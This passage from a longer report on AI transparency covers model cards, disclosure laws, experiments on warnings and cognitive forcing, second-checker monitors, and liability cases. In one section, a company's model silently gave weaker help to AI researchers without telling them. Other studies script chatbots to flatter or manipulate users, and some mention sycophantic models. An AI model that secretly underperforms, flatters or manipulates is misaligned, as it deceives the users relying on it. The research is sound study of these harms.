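Other readers have different powers. A hospital can refuse to buy a model or restrict it to certain wards. An insurer could charge more to cover a use that the developer advises against. A journalist can publicise a failure, and a regulator can investigate it. Research institutes can check the card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. All these reactions put pressure on the developer, as in the supplier's half of the transparency action cycle.

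The indirect route fails when the reader's interests differ from those of the people at risk. A landlord who uses software to screen tenants loses little when it wrongly rejects a good applicant, as long as he has others. He may read about that failure in the model card and buy the software anyway. The rejected applicants need a regulator or a journalist to read the card too.

### How readers got a hidden safeguard changed

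The June 2026 card also led to a change in the product it described. In the original version, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help to people developing advanced language models, without users knowing when this was happening. The company was worried about speeding up AI development, and it estimated that the weaker help would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Jonathon Ready spotted the passage and wrote a post called *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. On 10 June, the day after the card came out, Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his widely read blog and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Many AI researchers were angry. By 11 June, Willison (2026) was reporting that Anthropic had apologised and would make the safeguard visible, so that users whose requests triggered it would see that an older model, Opus 4.8,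 was answering instead. Anthropic revised the card the same day.

Without the card, researchers might have noticed some poor answers, but they would have struggled to prove that Anthropic had weakened them on purpose. Because a few people read the card closely, every affected user can now see when the safeguard applies to their request. Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison wanted the company to drop it. Anthropic had originally hidden the safeguard partly because a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, so the visible one may block more requests that are harmless.

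This case was unusually favourable. The passage revealed a decision that Anthropic could reverse in days, whereas a tendency to invent facts can take years to reduce. The decision also affected experts with large audiences. A passage about worse answers in Swahili might not have drawn the same attention. Even professional readers missed the disclosure. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation didn't mention the restriction, although the card had disclosed it.

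### Stating a limit so that people can use it

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements of where an AI tends to fail, which they call behaviour descriptions. They recruited 225 people online, about 25 for each version of each task. Each person sorted 30 hotel reviews into real and fake, 30 satellite images into ten types, or 30 birds into ten species.

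Some people worked alone. Others saw answers from a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group saw the same answers, plus a description such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" next to ten of the items. Those ten items came from two categories that the AI handled badly, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. The AI was right on three of those ten items and 19 of the other 20.

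| Task | Gain over working alone, with AI and descriptions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | About 14 points | 6 to 22 |
| Birds | About 8 points | 0 to 16 |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | |

The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. People with descriptions did not score significantly higher overall in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers, so much of the gain may have come from the answers rather than the descriptions. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate on their own and had little to learn from a weaker AI.

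The woodpeckers provide the best evidence for the descriptions. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions prevented this. People also tended to rely on the AI more for items without a description, which it nearly always got right.

The descriptions did not help people with the hotel reviews they described. This is surprising, because there were only two possible answers. If an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on the ten described reviews and followed it on the rest would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. Participants averaged less than 73%, the score they would have got by always following the AI. Cabrera and colleagues think that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Telling them "For reviews like this, the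 opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of an AI system's behavior be actionable, simple, and limited to failures that are common or serious. Their descriptions appeared beside the item people were judging, whereas a model card is a separate document, so applying this advice to cards takes some guesswork. The best approach is probably to write each limit as a sentence that a buyer can copy into the product. "Performance may vary on handwritten documents" would not help someone using the product. A more useful version, with invented figures, would be: "In our tests, the model misread the total on 12 of 100 handwritten invoices. Check handwritten totals before you pay."

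### What the law requires and what evaluators can see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one. The report, which can be a system card, must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit such risks. The law also requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state within 15 days.

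New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Both laws mainly cover disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without mentioning that its model invents quotations, so buyers still have to ask about everyday failures.

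A card also contains only what the company chose to write. Evaluators who work inside the company can check more. Anthropic reports that outside testers tried different versions of its June model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and that their findings contributed to its decision to launch. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

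These evaluators can check whether a company ran its tests as described, which outside readers of a model card cannot do. However, the companies agreed to the arrangements voluntarily and helped set the terms. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Choosing the reader, the decision, the failures and the form

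Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, urge companies to ask who a disclosure is for and which decisions it might inform. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, but the advice is sound whoever gives it. A card's author can start with a list like this one:

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
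| Hospital buyer | Whether to buy the model, and for which patients | Error rates for similar patients, and a list of groups nobody has tested |
| App developer | Which safeguards to add | Failures that the company fixed only in its own app |
| Outside evaluator | Whether to believe the results | Test methods, the exact version tested, and any overlap with training data |
| Person refused a loan | Whether to appeal | Known errors for people in similar circumstances, and where to complain |

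The author should include the failures that could change what the reader decides, and leave out the rest or move them to an appendix. A rare failure that could kill someone belongs near the top, ahead of common ones that users will spot at once. The author should also state what nobody has tested, because a buyer may otherwise take the omission as a good sign.

A model card should give each kind of reader a separate page with links to the full evidence. A 319-page card is useful to an evaluator who wants to check a method, but a hospital buyer may never find the three paragraphs that concern her. The card should list each limitation with a date and model version, since an update can remove a failure or introduce one. After such an update, the developer should write directly to the affected customers, because few of them will reread the whole card.

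## Testing whether a disclosure changes behaviour

Only a test can show whether clerks who read the notice "Check handwritten totals before you pay" go on to check the totals. Researchers have to specify the behaviour that should change, compare people who see the notice with people who don't, plant errors, and record what people do with them. The test also has to last long enough for people to get used to the notice.

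### Naming the behaviour

A useful target describes something an observer could see, such as "When the AI misreads a total, the clerk corrects it before paying". A target such as "Clerks are more aware of the AI's limits" is too vague, because a clerk could be aware of them and still pay the wrong amount.

Suppose a user is paying an invoice and an AI gives her the wrong total. To correct it, she has to doubt the AI's figure, look at the invoice, notice that the two differ and change the figure. Blanchard and colleagues call the doubt "scepticism" and looking at the invoice "verification", and they recommend recording attempted checks separately from successful ones. The amount she pays shows only whether she relied on the AI. If she pays the wrong amount, a designer who measured only the payment can't tell whether to make the warning more noticeable or the invoice easier to read.

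All 18 studies in the main table of Blanchard and colleagues' review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Only a few experiments support that ranking, and it is mostly unclear whether the warnings failed to raise doubts or raised doubts that people didn't act on. No study varied the subject to test whether people check, for example, medical answers more carefully than travel tips.

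### Four groups to compare

Researchers should assign people at random to four groups:

- One group sees no notice.
- One sees a sham notice, which has the same size, position and delay as the real ones but a neutral text, such as "Answer produced at 14:32".
- One sees a general warning, such as "This answer may be wrong".
- One sees a case-specific signal on doubtful answers only, such as "The total on this invoice was hard to read".

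| Comparison | What a difference between the groups shows |
|---|---|
| No notice and sham notice | The effect of the interruption, the wait and the space taken up |
| Sham notice and general warning | The effect of telling people that errors are possible |
| General warning and case-specific signal | The effect of showing people which answers are doubtful |
| No notice and case-specific signal | The total effect of adding the signal to the product |

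The sham matters because anything that makes people pause may give them time to spot a mistake. *How pictorial warnings change parents' purchases of sugar-sweetened beverage for their children* (Hall, Grummon and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that used one. In a laboratory set up as a convenience store, 325 parents chose a drink for their child. Some parents saw sugary drinks with picture warnings about diabetes or heart damage, while the others saw the same drinks with a barcode label, which controlled for the presence of a label and the branding it covered. The researchers disguised the purpose of the study and gave parents the drink they had chosen, so the choice was real. The warnings cut purchases of sugary drinks by 17%.

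Few researchers compare a warning with another label. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption* reviewed 14 trials of warnings on food and alcohol, and 13 compared the warning with no label.

A case-specific signal appears on fewer answers than a general warning, so people may notice it more just because it is rarer. Researchers with enough participants can add a fifth group, who see equally frequent signals on randomly chosen answers. If the random signals work just as well, the benefit of the real ones doesn't come from which answers they mark.

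### Planting errors and recording what people do

To test whether people follow wrong advice, researchers need to know which advice is wrong, and the easiest way to be sure is to plant the errors. Bo and colleagues made right and wrong advice equally common, which gave them plenty of data on both. But an AI that is wrong half the time may make people unusually suspicious. Keeping errors about as rare as they are in the real product better reflects how people would behave when using it, though each person then has to see many more answers to encounter enough errors.

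Planting is harder in a live conversation because the AI writes something new each time. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) scripted when a chatbot would try to manipulate people, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand, as they planned a trip or researched a work presentation. Human coders then read the conversations, and their judgments mostly matched the script.

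Each attempt at manipulation led to a decision, so the team could count how often people made the choice the chatbot steered them towards. Participants could also flag manipulative messages, but 80% of the 150 never did. People who got an alert at the moment of manipulation still went along with the manipulation less often than those who got no help (53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7%). If the team had counted only flags, it would have concluded that the alerts did nothing. But each group had only about 30 people, and nobody saw a sham alert, so the interruption itself may explain part of the difference.

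Many uses of a chatbot have no single moment when someone accepts or rejects its advice. For these uses, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final draft, tracking whether people check that text, and following up days or weeks later. A researcher could plant a wrong date in a suggested paragraph and check whether it appears in the report the person hands in. Researchers can also learn from the small actions people take as they work. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues logged how 77 people worked with an AI that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly.

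### When less overreliance means fewer right answers

A test has to count right advice as well as wrong. Suppose an AI answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose also that people who reject right advice end up with a wrong answer, and people who reject wrong advice find the right answer half the time.

| Notice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right answers from following | Right answers from rejecting | Total right |
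|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 720 | 30 | 750 |
| General warning | 80% | 60% | 640 | 40 | 680 |
| Case-specific signal | 88% | 40% | 704 | 60 | 764 |

Both notices reduced overreliance, but only the signal helped people overall. The general warning stopped people following 20 wrong answers, and they answered 10 of those questions correctly. But it also made them reject 80 more right answers, so they ended up with 70 fewer correct answers.

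If the AI is right a share $a$ of the time, and people who reject wrong advice find the right answer a share $q$ of the time, a notice increases the number of right answers when

$$(1-a)\times q\times(\text{fall in following wrong advice}) > a\times(\text{fall in following right advice})$$

Here $a$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.5, so the fall for wrong advice has to be more than eight times the fall for right advice. With the signal, it was 15 times as large (30 points against 2). With the general warning, the two falls were equal, so a warning like that would help only if the AI were right less than a third of the time.

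Bo and colleagues use the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, which can appear to improve even when people get more answers wrong. With the general warning, the ratio rises from 1.29 to 1.33, but people get 70 more answers wrong.

The total treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. The general warning prevents 20 mistakes caused by following the AI but adds 90 that people make on their own. It would still be worth having if following the AI's wrong advice did more than four and a half times as much harm as any other mistake, as it might with drug doses.

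People who followed the AI every time would get 800 right, more than any group in the table. But the example makes the harsh assumption that people who reject right advice never find the right answer. If half of them looked the question up and returned to the AI's answer, the totals would be 790 with no notice, 760 with the warning and 812 with the signal. Only the people with the signal would then do better than the AI alone. The harm from wariness therefore depends on whether people check the advice or just reject it, which is another reason to record checking separately.

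### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall from 70% to 60% in how often people follow wrong advice. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the notice does nothing, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. If each person judges one wrong answer, the number needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

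where $p_1$ is 0.7, $p_2$ is 0.6 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.65. This comes to about 356 people per group, or 1,424 for four groups. A stricter threshold that allows for three comparisons raises it to about 475 per group.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a fall from 70% to 40%, like the one the signal produced in the example, takes 42 people per group, but detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes nearly 1,400. The signal also reduced how often people followed right advice, from 90% to 88%, and detecting that fall would take more than 3,800 people per group. A small test could therefore easily find the signal's benefit and miss its harm.

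The same calculation shows that some published results rest on too little data. On Bo and colleagues' logic problems, the disclaimer reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 56% to 44%. Detecting a drop of that size reliably takes about 270 judgments of wrong advice in each group. The study had only about 200 answers to these problems per group, and some of those were given after correct advice.

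A study needs fewer people if each person judges several wrong answers, but the reduction is less than proportional because someone who trusts one wrong answer tends to trust the others. If each person judges $m$ wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgments is $\rho$, the total number of judgments has to rise by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs about 100 people instead of 356.

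Researchers can accidentally lose the statistical power that comes from measuring each person repeatedly. *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels* describes a two-week trial whose sample size was based on having many observations from each smoker. The survey at the end collected only one from each, so it had less power. It still found significant effects, which suggests that those effects were fairly large.

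### Showing that a notice makes no real difference

A test that finds no significant difference may have missed one. Researchers often conclude from such a result that there is no effect, a mistake that *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) addresses. An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no statistical method can prove that it is exactly zero. Researchers first have to decide the smallest effect that would matter. For lower back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives one possible threshold of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

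The smallest change worth having from a notice might be 5 percentage points in how often people follow wrong advice. The researchers then run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and the other to check whether they rule out a rise that large. If the data rule out both, the notice makes no practical difference. A shortcut is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and 5 points.

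A test with 356 people per group would fail this check even if both groups followed exactly 70% of the wrong advice, because its interval for the difference would run from about −5.7 to 5.7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of showing that a notice is useless when it is, a test needs about 1,440 people per group. So a test can be big enough to detect a large benefit but far too small to rule out a modest one.

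Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether labelling a persuasive chatbot as AI changed its effect on people's support for a policy. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the label counted as equivalent to no label. That limit was generous, because the chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label, and a label that prevented 3 of those points, nearly a quarter of the effect, could still have counted as making no difference. But the interval is narrow enough to conclude that the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of the effect.

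The evidence against sycophancy banners is less conclusive. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. The shorter warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08, but the 95% interval includes reductions of up to 0.19, and the interval for the longer warning includes reductions of up to 0.20. By the team's own threshold, neither result rules out a meaningful reduction. The result for willingness to make amends is clearer, at least for the longer warning, which increased it by at most 0.09. The abstract accurately says that the warnings do "not reliably reduce" the flattery's influence, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim.

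### Other ways a test can mislead

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of warnings in everyday chatbot use, and it shows how hard these tests are to get right. The researchers built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each answer from ChatGPT or Claude and flag problems such as possible made-up information or flattery. In the first week, the extension recorded its flags but hid them from the 45 participants. In the second week, the participants could see them.

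**Self-report in place of behaviour.** Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but the logs show a much smaller change. People asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their own accounts also conflicted. On average, they reported less checking of every kind in the second week than in the first, but two to three weeks after the study, 26 said they were checking more than before it began. The logs also missed any checking that people did in another browser tab.

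Some experiments make people pay more attention to a disclosure than ordinary users would. In one, participants could earn up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to read them. In another, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their disclosure on the screen for at least ten seconds before people could continue. These designs are good for testing whether information works once people have read it. If a notice fails even then, making it bigger is unlikely to help. If it succeeds, the designer still has to test it on people who are free to ignore it.

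Half of the participants in the single-session experiment by Bo and colleagues finished in less than ten minutes, too soon to get used to a disclaimer, so the experiment may overstate the disclaimer's lasting effect. A short test could also understate the effect of a coloured mark, because people may need several days to learn what it means. A test should therefore measure behaviour on the first day and again after weeks of normal use.

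**No baseline.** Without the week of hidden flags, nobody could have said whether 10.8% was high or low. But everyone switched to visible flags at the same point, so the change could also reflect different conversations in the second week. Keeping the flags hidden for a random half of the participants would have solved this. Experiments on advice also need a baseline for what people would answer on their own, because someone who agrees with an AI might have given that answer anyway. Asking people for their own answer first reveals this, but it also makes them think harder. A separate group with no AI provides the baseline without changing how the other participants behave.

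### Why AI companies publish so few field trials

An AI company could run a much better test than any of these by showing four versions of a notice to randomly chosen users, following them for months and collecting thousands of observations a day. Google ran a field experiment of this kind on Chrome's security warnings. Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of how users respond to chatbots' invented answers are rare. No AI company appears to have published a randomised trial of the standing warning near its text box.

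One likely reason is that either result could be awkward for the company. Critics and courts may ask why it relied on a warning that does nothing, and people may use the product less if the warning works. Elangovan and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to maximise engagement and revenue, which may not match what is good for users.

Field trials are also difficult. A company can't plant a false drug dose in a real patient's conversation, so it has to find the AI's natural errors afterwards. Experts could grade a random sample of answers. Some errors are easier to detect, such as code that fails its tests or a quotation that doesn't appear in the source. The company can't see much of the checking people do, such as using a search engine or phoning a colleague. Studying private conversations also requires consent, which shrinks and skews the sample. Of the 419 people who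 started the sign-up survey for *Safety Nudges*, 134 were eligible and 45 completed the study.

A company that wants outsiders to believe its results could publish its plan before the trial, then report how often people in each group followed right and wrong answers, with confidence intervals. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check the data without the company releasing anyone's conversations. Researchers could also run a trial without the chatbot company's cooperation by using a browser extension. A university could recruit several hundred users, randomly assign half to see visible flags and half to see a sham label, and compare what they do three months later.

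## Choosing what to add when information is not enough

When a test shows that a notice fails to prevent most of a harm, the designer has to add something else. Safety engineers normally try to remove the hazard first, then guard against whatever remains, and rely on warnings only for what guards can't stop. ISO 12100, the international standard for safe machinery, follows this order. A factory can redesign a press so nobody has to reach into it, fit a guard that stops it when a hand comes near, or put up a sign. The sign comes last because it works only if every worker remembers it on every shift.

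The AI counterparts are training the fault out of the model, blocking or delaying the harmful act, and informing the person. If a hospital chatbot sometimes invents drug doses, the developer can make it look them up in an official list. If it still gets some wrong, software can hold back any dose outside the normal range until a pharmacist approves it. A note asking nurses to check doses is then needed only for errors within that range. The EU AI Act sets the same order for managing the risks of high-risk systems.

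The order has exceptions. A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't remove the model's faults, but it may be able to add a guard within a week. Removing a hazard can also remove the benefit. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss drug doses will never give a wrong one, but it also can't help a nurse who needs to check a dose.

### Training the fault out

Changing the model protects even people who never read notices. The banners Ibrahim and colleagues tested removed only about an eighth of flattery's effect on how right people felt in a conflict. A chatbot that didn't flatter would avoid this effect altogether.

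Developers have made some progress in reducing sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. But it did not measure whether users made better decisions. Many users also missed the warmth of the older GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

Training can also introduce faults. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew after the chatbot began validating harmful and delusional statements. Because an update can do this, developers need to repeat their tests after each one. A partial fix can also make the remaining flattery harder to spot, as it did in simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

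To reduce invented facts, a company can have the model search a set of checked documents before it answers. Blanchard and colleagues note that this improves the information itself, whereas a disclaimer only affects how people respond to it. The model can still misread a document or find one that is out of date.

### Making people decide first

If the fault remains, a designer can add friction, a step that deliberately slows people down. Cognitive forcing is friction that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

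*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test with AI. In it, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

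| Result | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI.

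Forcing also brought almost no gain across all the questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the 19-point improvement on those questions alone would have raised the total by nearly five points. The total rose by only one point, which suggests that people did about five points worse on the questions where the AI was right. This is a rough estimate because the published averages are adjusted, but it fits a general problem with friction, which can make people rely less on good advice as well as bad.

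Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy hard thinking with people who don't. Among those who enjoy it, forcing cut the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap between the groups. But both groups improved at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The groups differed more clearly on the whole task, which also required choosing a good replacement.

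In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says participants disliked the forcing designs, but their ratings show a milder reaction. When participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, the score fell from 3.78 to 3.62, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was statistically significant only among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also benefited most. However, participants had no other tool to switch to, and another expert in the article warns that consumers typically abandon products that demand mental effort, no matter how much the effort improves their decisions.

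### Forcing with language models

Later experiments have been less encouraging. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested alerts about a manipulative chatbot, only the plain alert did significantly better than no help. People who also had to write a reply to the alert went along with the manipulation 63.0% of the time, about nine percentage points more often than those who saw the plain alert. The groups were too small to show that writing a reply made things worse, but the result gives no reason to require one. The same paper cites a 2026 study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

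In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging each draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, some had to do both, and some got no questions.

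According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who got them accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. The only significant difference was between them and the people asked what would happen if a step changed, who accepted the most. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with lower accuracy than no questions. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether either kind of question helps. Participants rated the questions about changing a step as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a safeguard by its popularity.

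### When friction costs people good advice

Friction does the most harm when the AI is better than the person. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw its opinion first, and others had to write down their own answers before seeing it. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Physicians averaged 75% without AI, so using it in either order was better than not using it.

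Having physicians decide first may have worked less well partly because of how the researchers set it up. The physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested it didn't. A product can avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the person's view.

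Forcing also takes time, which people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. The table shows average essay scores by when people could use a chatbot.

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes for the task | 30 minutes for the task |
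|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst when they had only ten minutes. With 30 minutes, they did as well as people who never had the chatbot, and apparently better than people who had it from the start. None of the differences between the 30-minute groups was significant on its own, but the overall reversal was. An employer who makes staff form their own view first, without giving them more time, may therefore get worse work.

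### Delays and pauses

A delay is the simplest kind of friction, but waiting alone may not make people think. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. When heavy traffic slowed the answers, visitors' ratings of them did not detectably change, but each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Follow-up questions are one way to test an answer, so a delay could reduce checking.

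A delay can even make an answer seem better. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which people who waited nine or twenty seconds for a chatbot to start answering rated its answers as more thoughtful than did people who waited two seconds. A developer who adds a pause to make people more skeptical could therefore make them trust the answer more. The 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment was more useful, probably because people had the meal in front of them and could work on the problem while they waited.

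The effort also has to go into the task itself. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made them draft their own answer before it replied. Another showed its answer only while they held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. All six made the work slower and harder, but they also made people feel that the text was more their own. Chen and Gero found that friction helped when people put their effort into the task and got in the way when they put it into managing the interface. They did not test whether any of the designs helped people catch errors.

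*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. The best place for a pause is probably after the answer and before an act that is hard to undo, such as a bank transfer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which briefly blocking risky actions made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. The crisis pause in California's AB 1988 would also need a human moderator to be available.

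### Safer defaults and second checkers

A default is what happens when a person does nothing, so a safe default protects people who aren't paying attention. An AI agent can save emails as drafts instead of sending them, or work on a copy of a folder instead of the original. Storing copies costs money, and people may turn off a default that gets in their way, as many users of coding agents have done with permission requests.

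The way an AI presents its output also sets a kind of default. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the biased AI instead gave a descriptive flag, such as one marking a call as mentioning violence, their decisions remained unbiased. A flag leaves the choice of response to the person. But flags would probably also weaken the influence of an AI whose recommendations were good.

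A second checker is another person or program that examines the AI's output. Poonsiriwong's alerts, for example, came from a separate AI that monitored the conversation. The team chose a model that could eventually run on the user's computer, because otherwise the checker would have to send private conversations to another company.

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It flags 16 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so only about a quarter of its alerts are correct. People may then ignore the alerts or reject right answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of wearable fact-checkers in which mistaken alerts steered people away from accurate information. A checker may also miss the same errors as the AI, and the traffic-light ratings that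 helped physicians in Lahore carry this risk.

### Who gets the blame

A warning can change who takes the blame for an error as well as how likely the error is. Once a product tells its user to check every answer, any mistake that gets through can look like the user's fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

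One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, who made serious mistakes after the autopilot disconnected. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and it returned control to them suddenly during an emergency. A programmer who approves an agent's unreadable command is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

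Ben Green makes a related criticism of the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), where he examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

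The evidence on automation bias supports much of Green's argument. The ratings in Lahore improved physicians' reasoning, so he may be too pessimistic about what people can do with better help. But that is a reason to test oversight in advance, as he proposes. An agency that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch has no basis for relying on them.

### What courts have decided

Courts have not always let organisations pass the blame to users. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The case leaves open whether a clear warning beside the chatbot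 would have protected the airline, because the decision did not depend on one.

Lawyers who file invented citations have received much less sympathy. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian custody dispute in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit her files. They also cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving material fabricated by AI by May 2026, though it can include only fabrications that somebody noticed.

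The outcomes are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever had both the duty and the means to check. A lawyer can look up a case before filing it, and the airline could have tested its chatbot, but the passenger had no good reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. By the same reasoning, a junior employee given three minutes to check a long AI-written report should bear less blame than the manager who set the schedule.

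Blanchard and colleagues add that an organisation can undo its own disclaimer by marketing the product as reliable. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, with a $193,000 penalty, for advertising its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

### Reasons to disclose anyway

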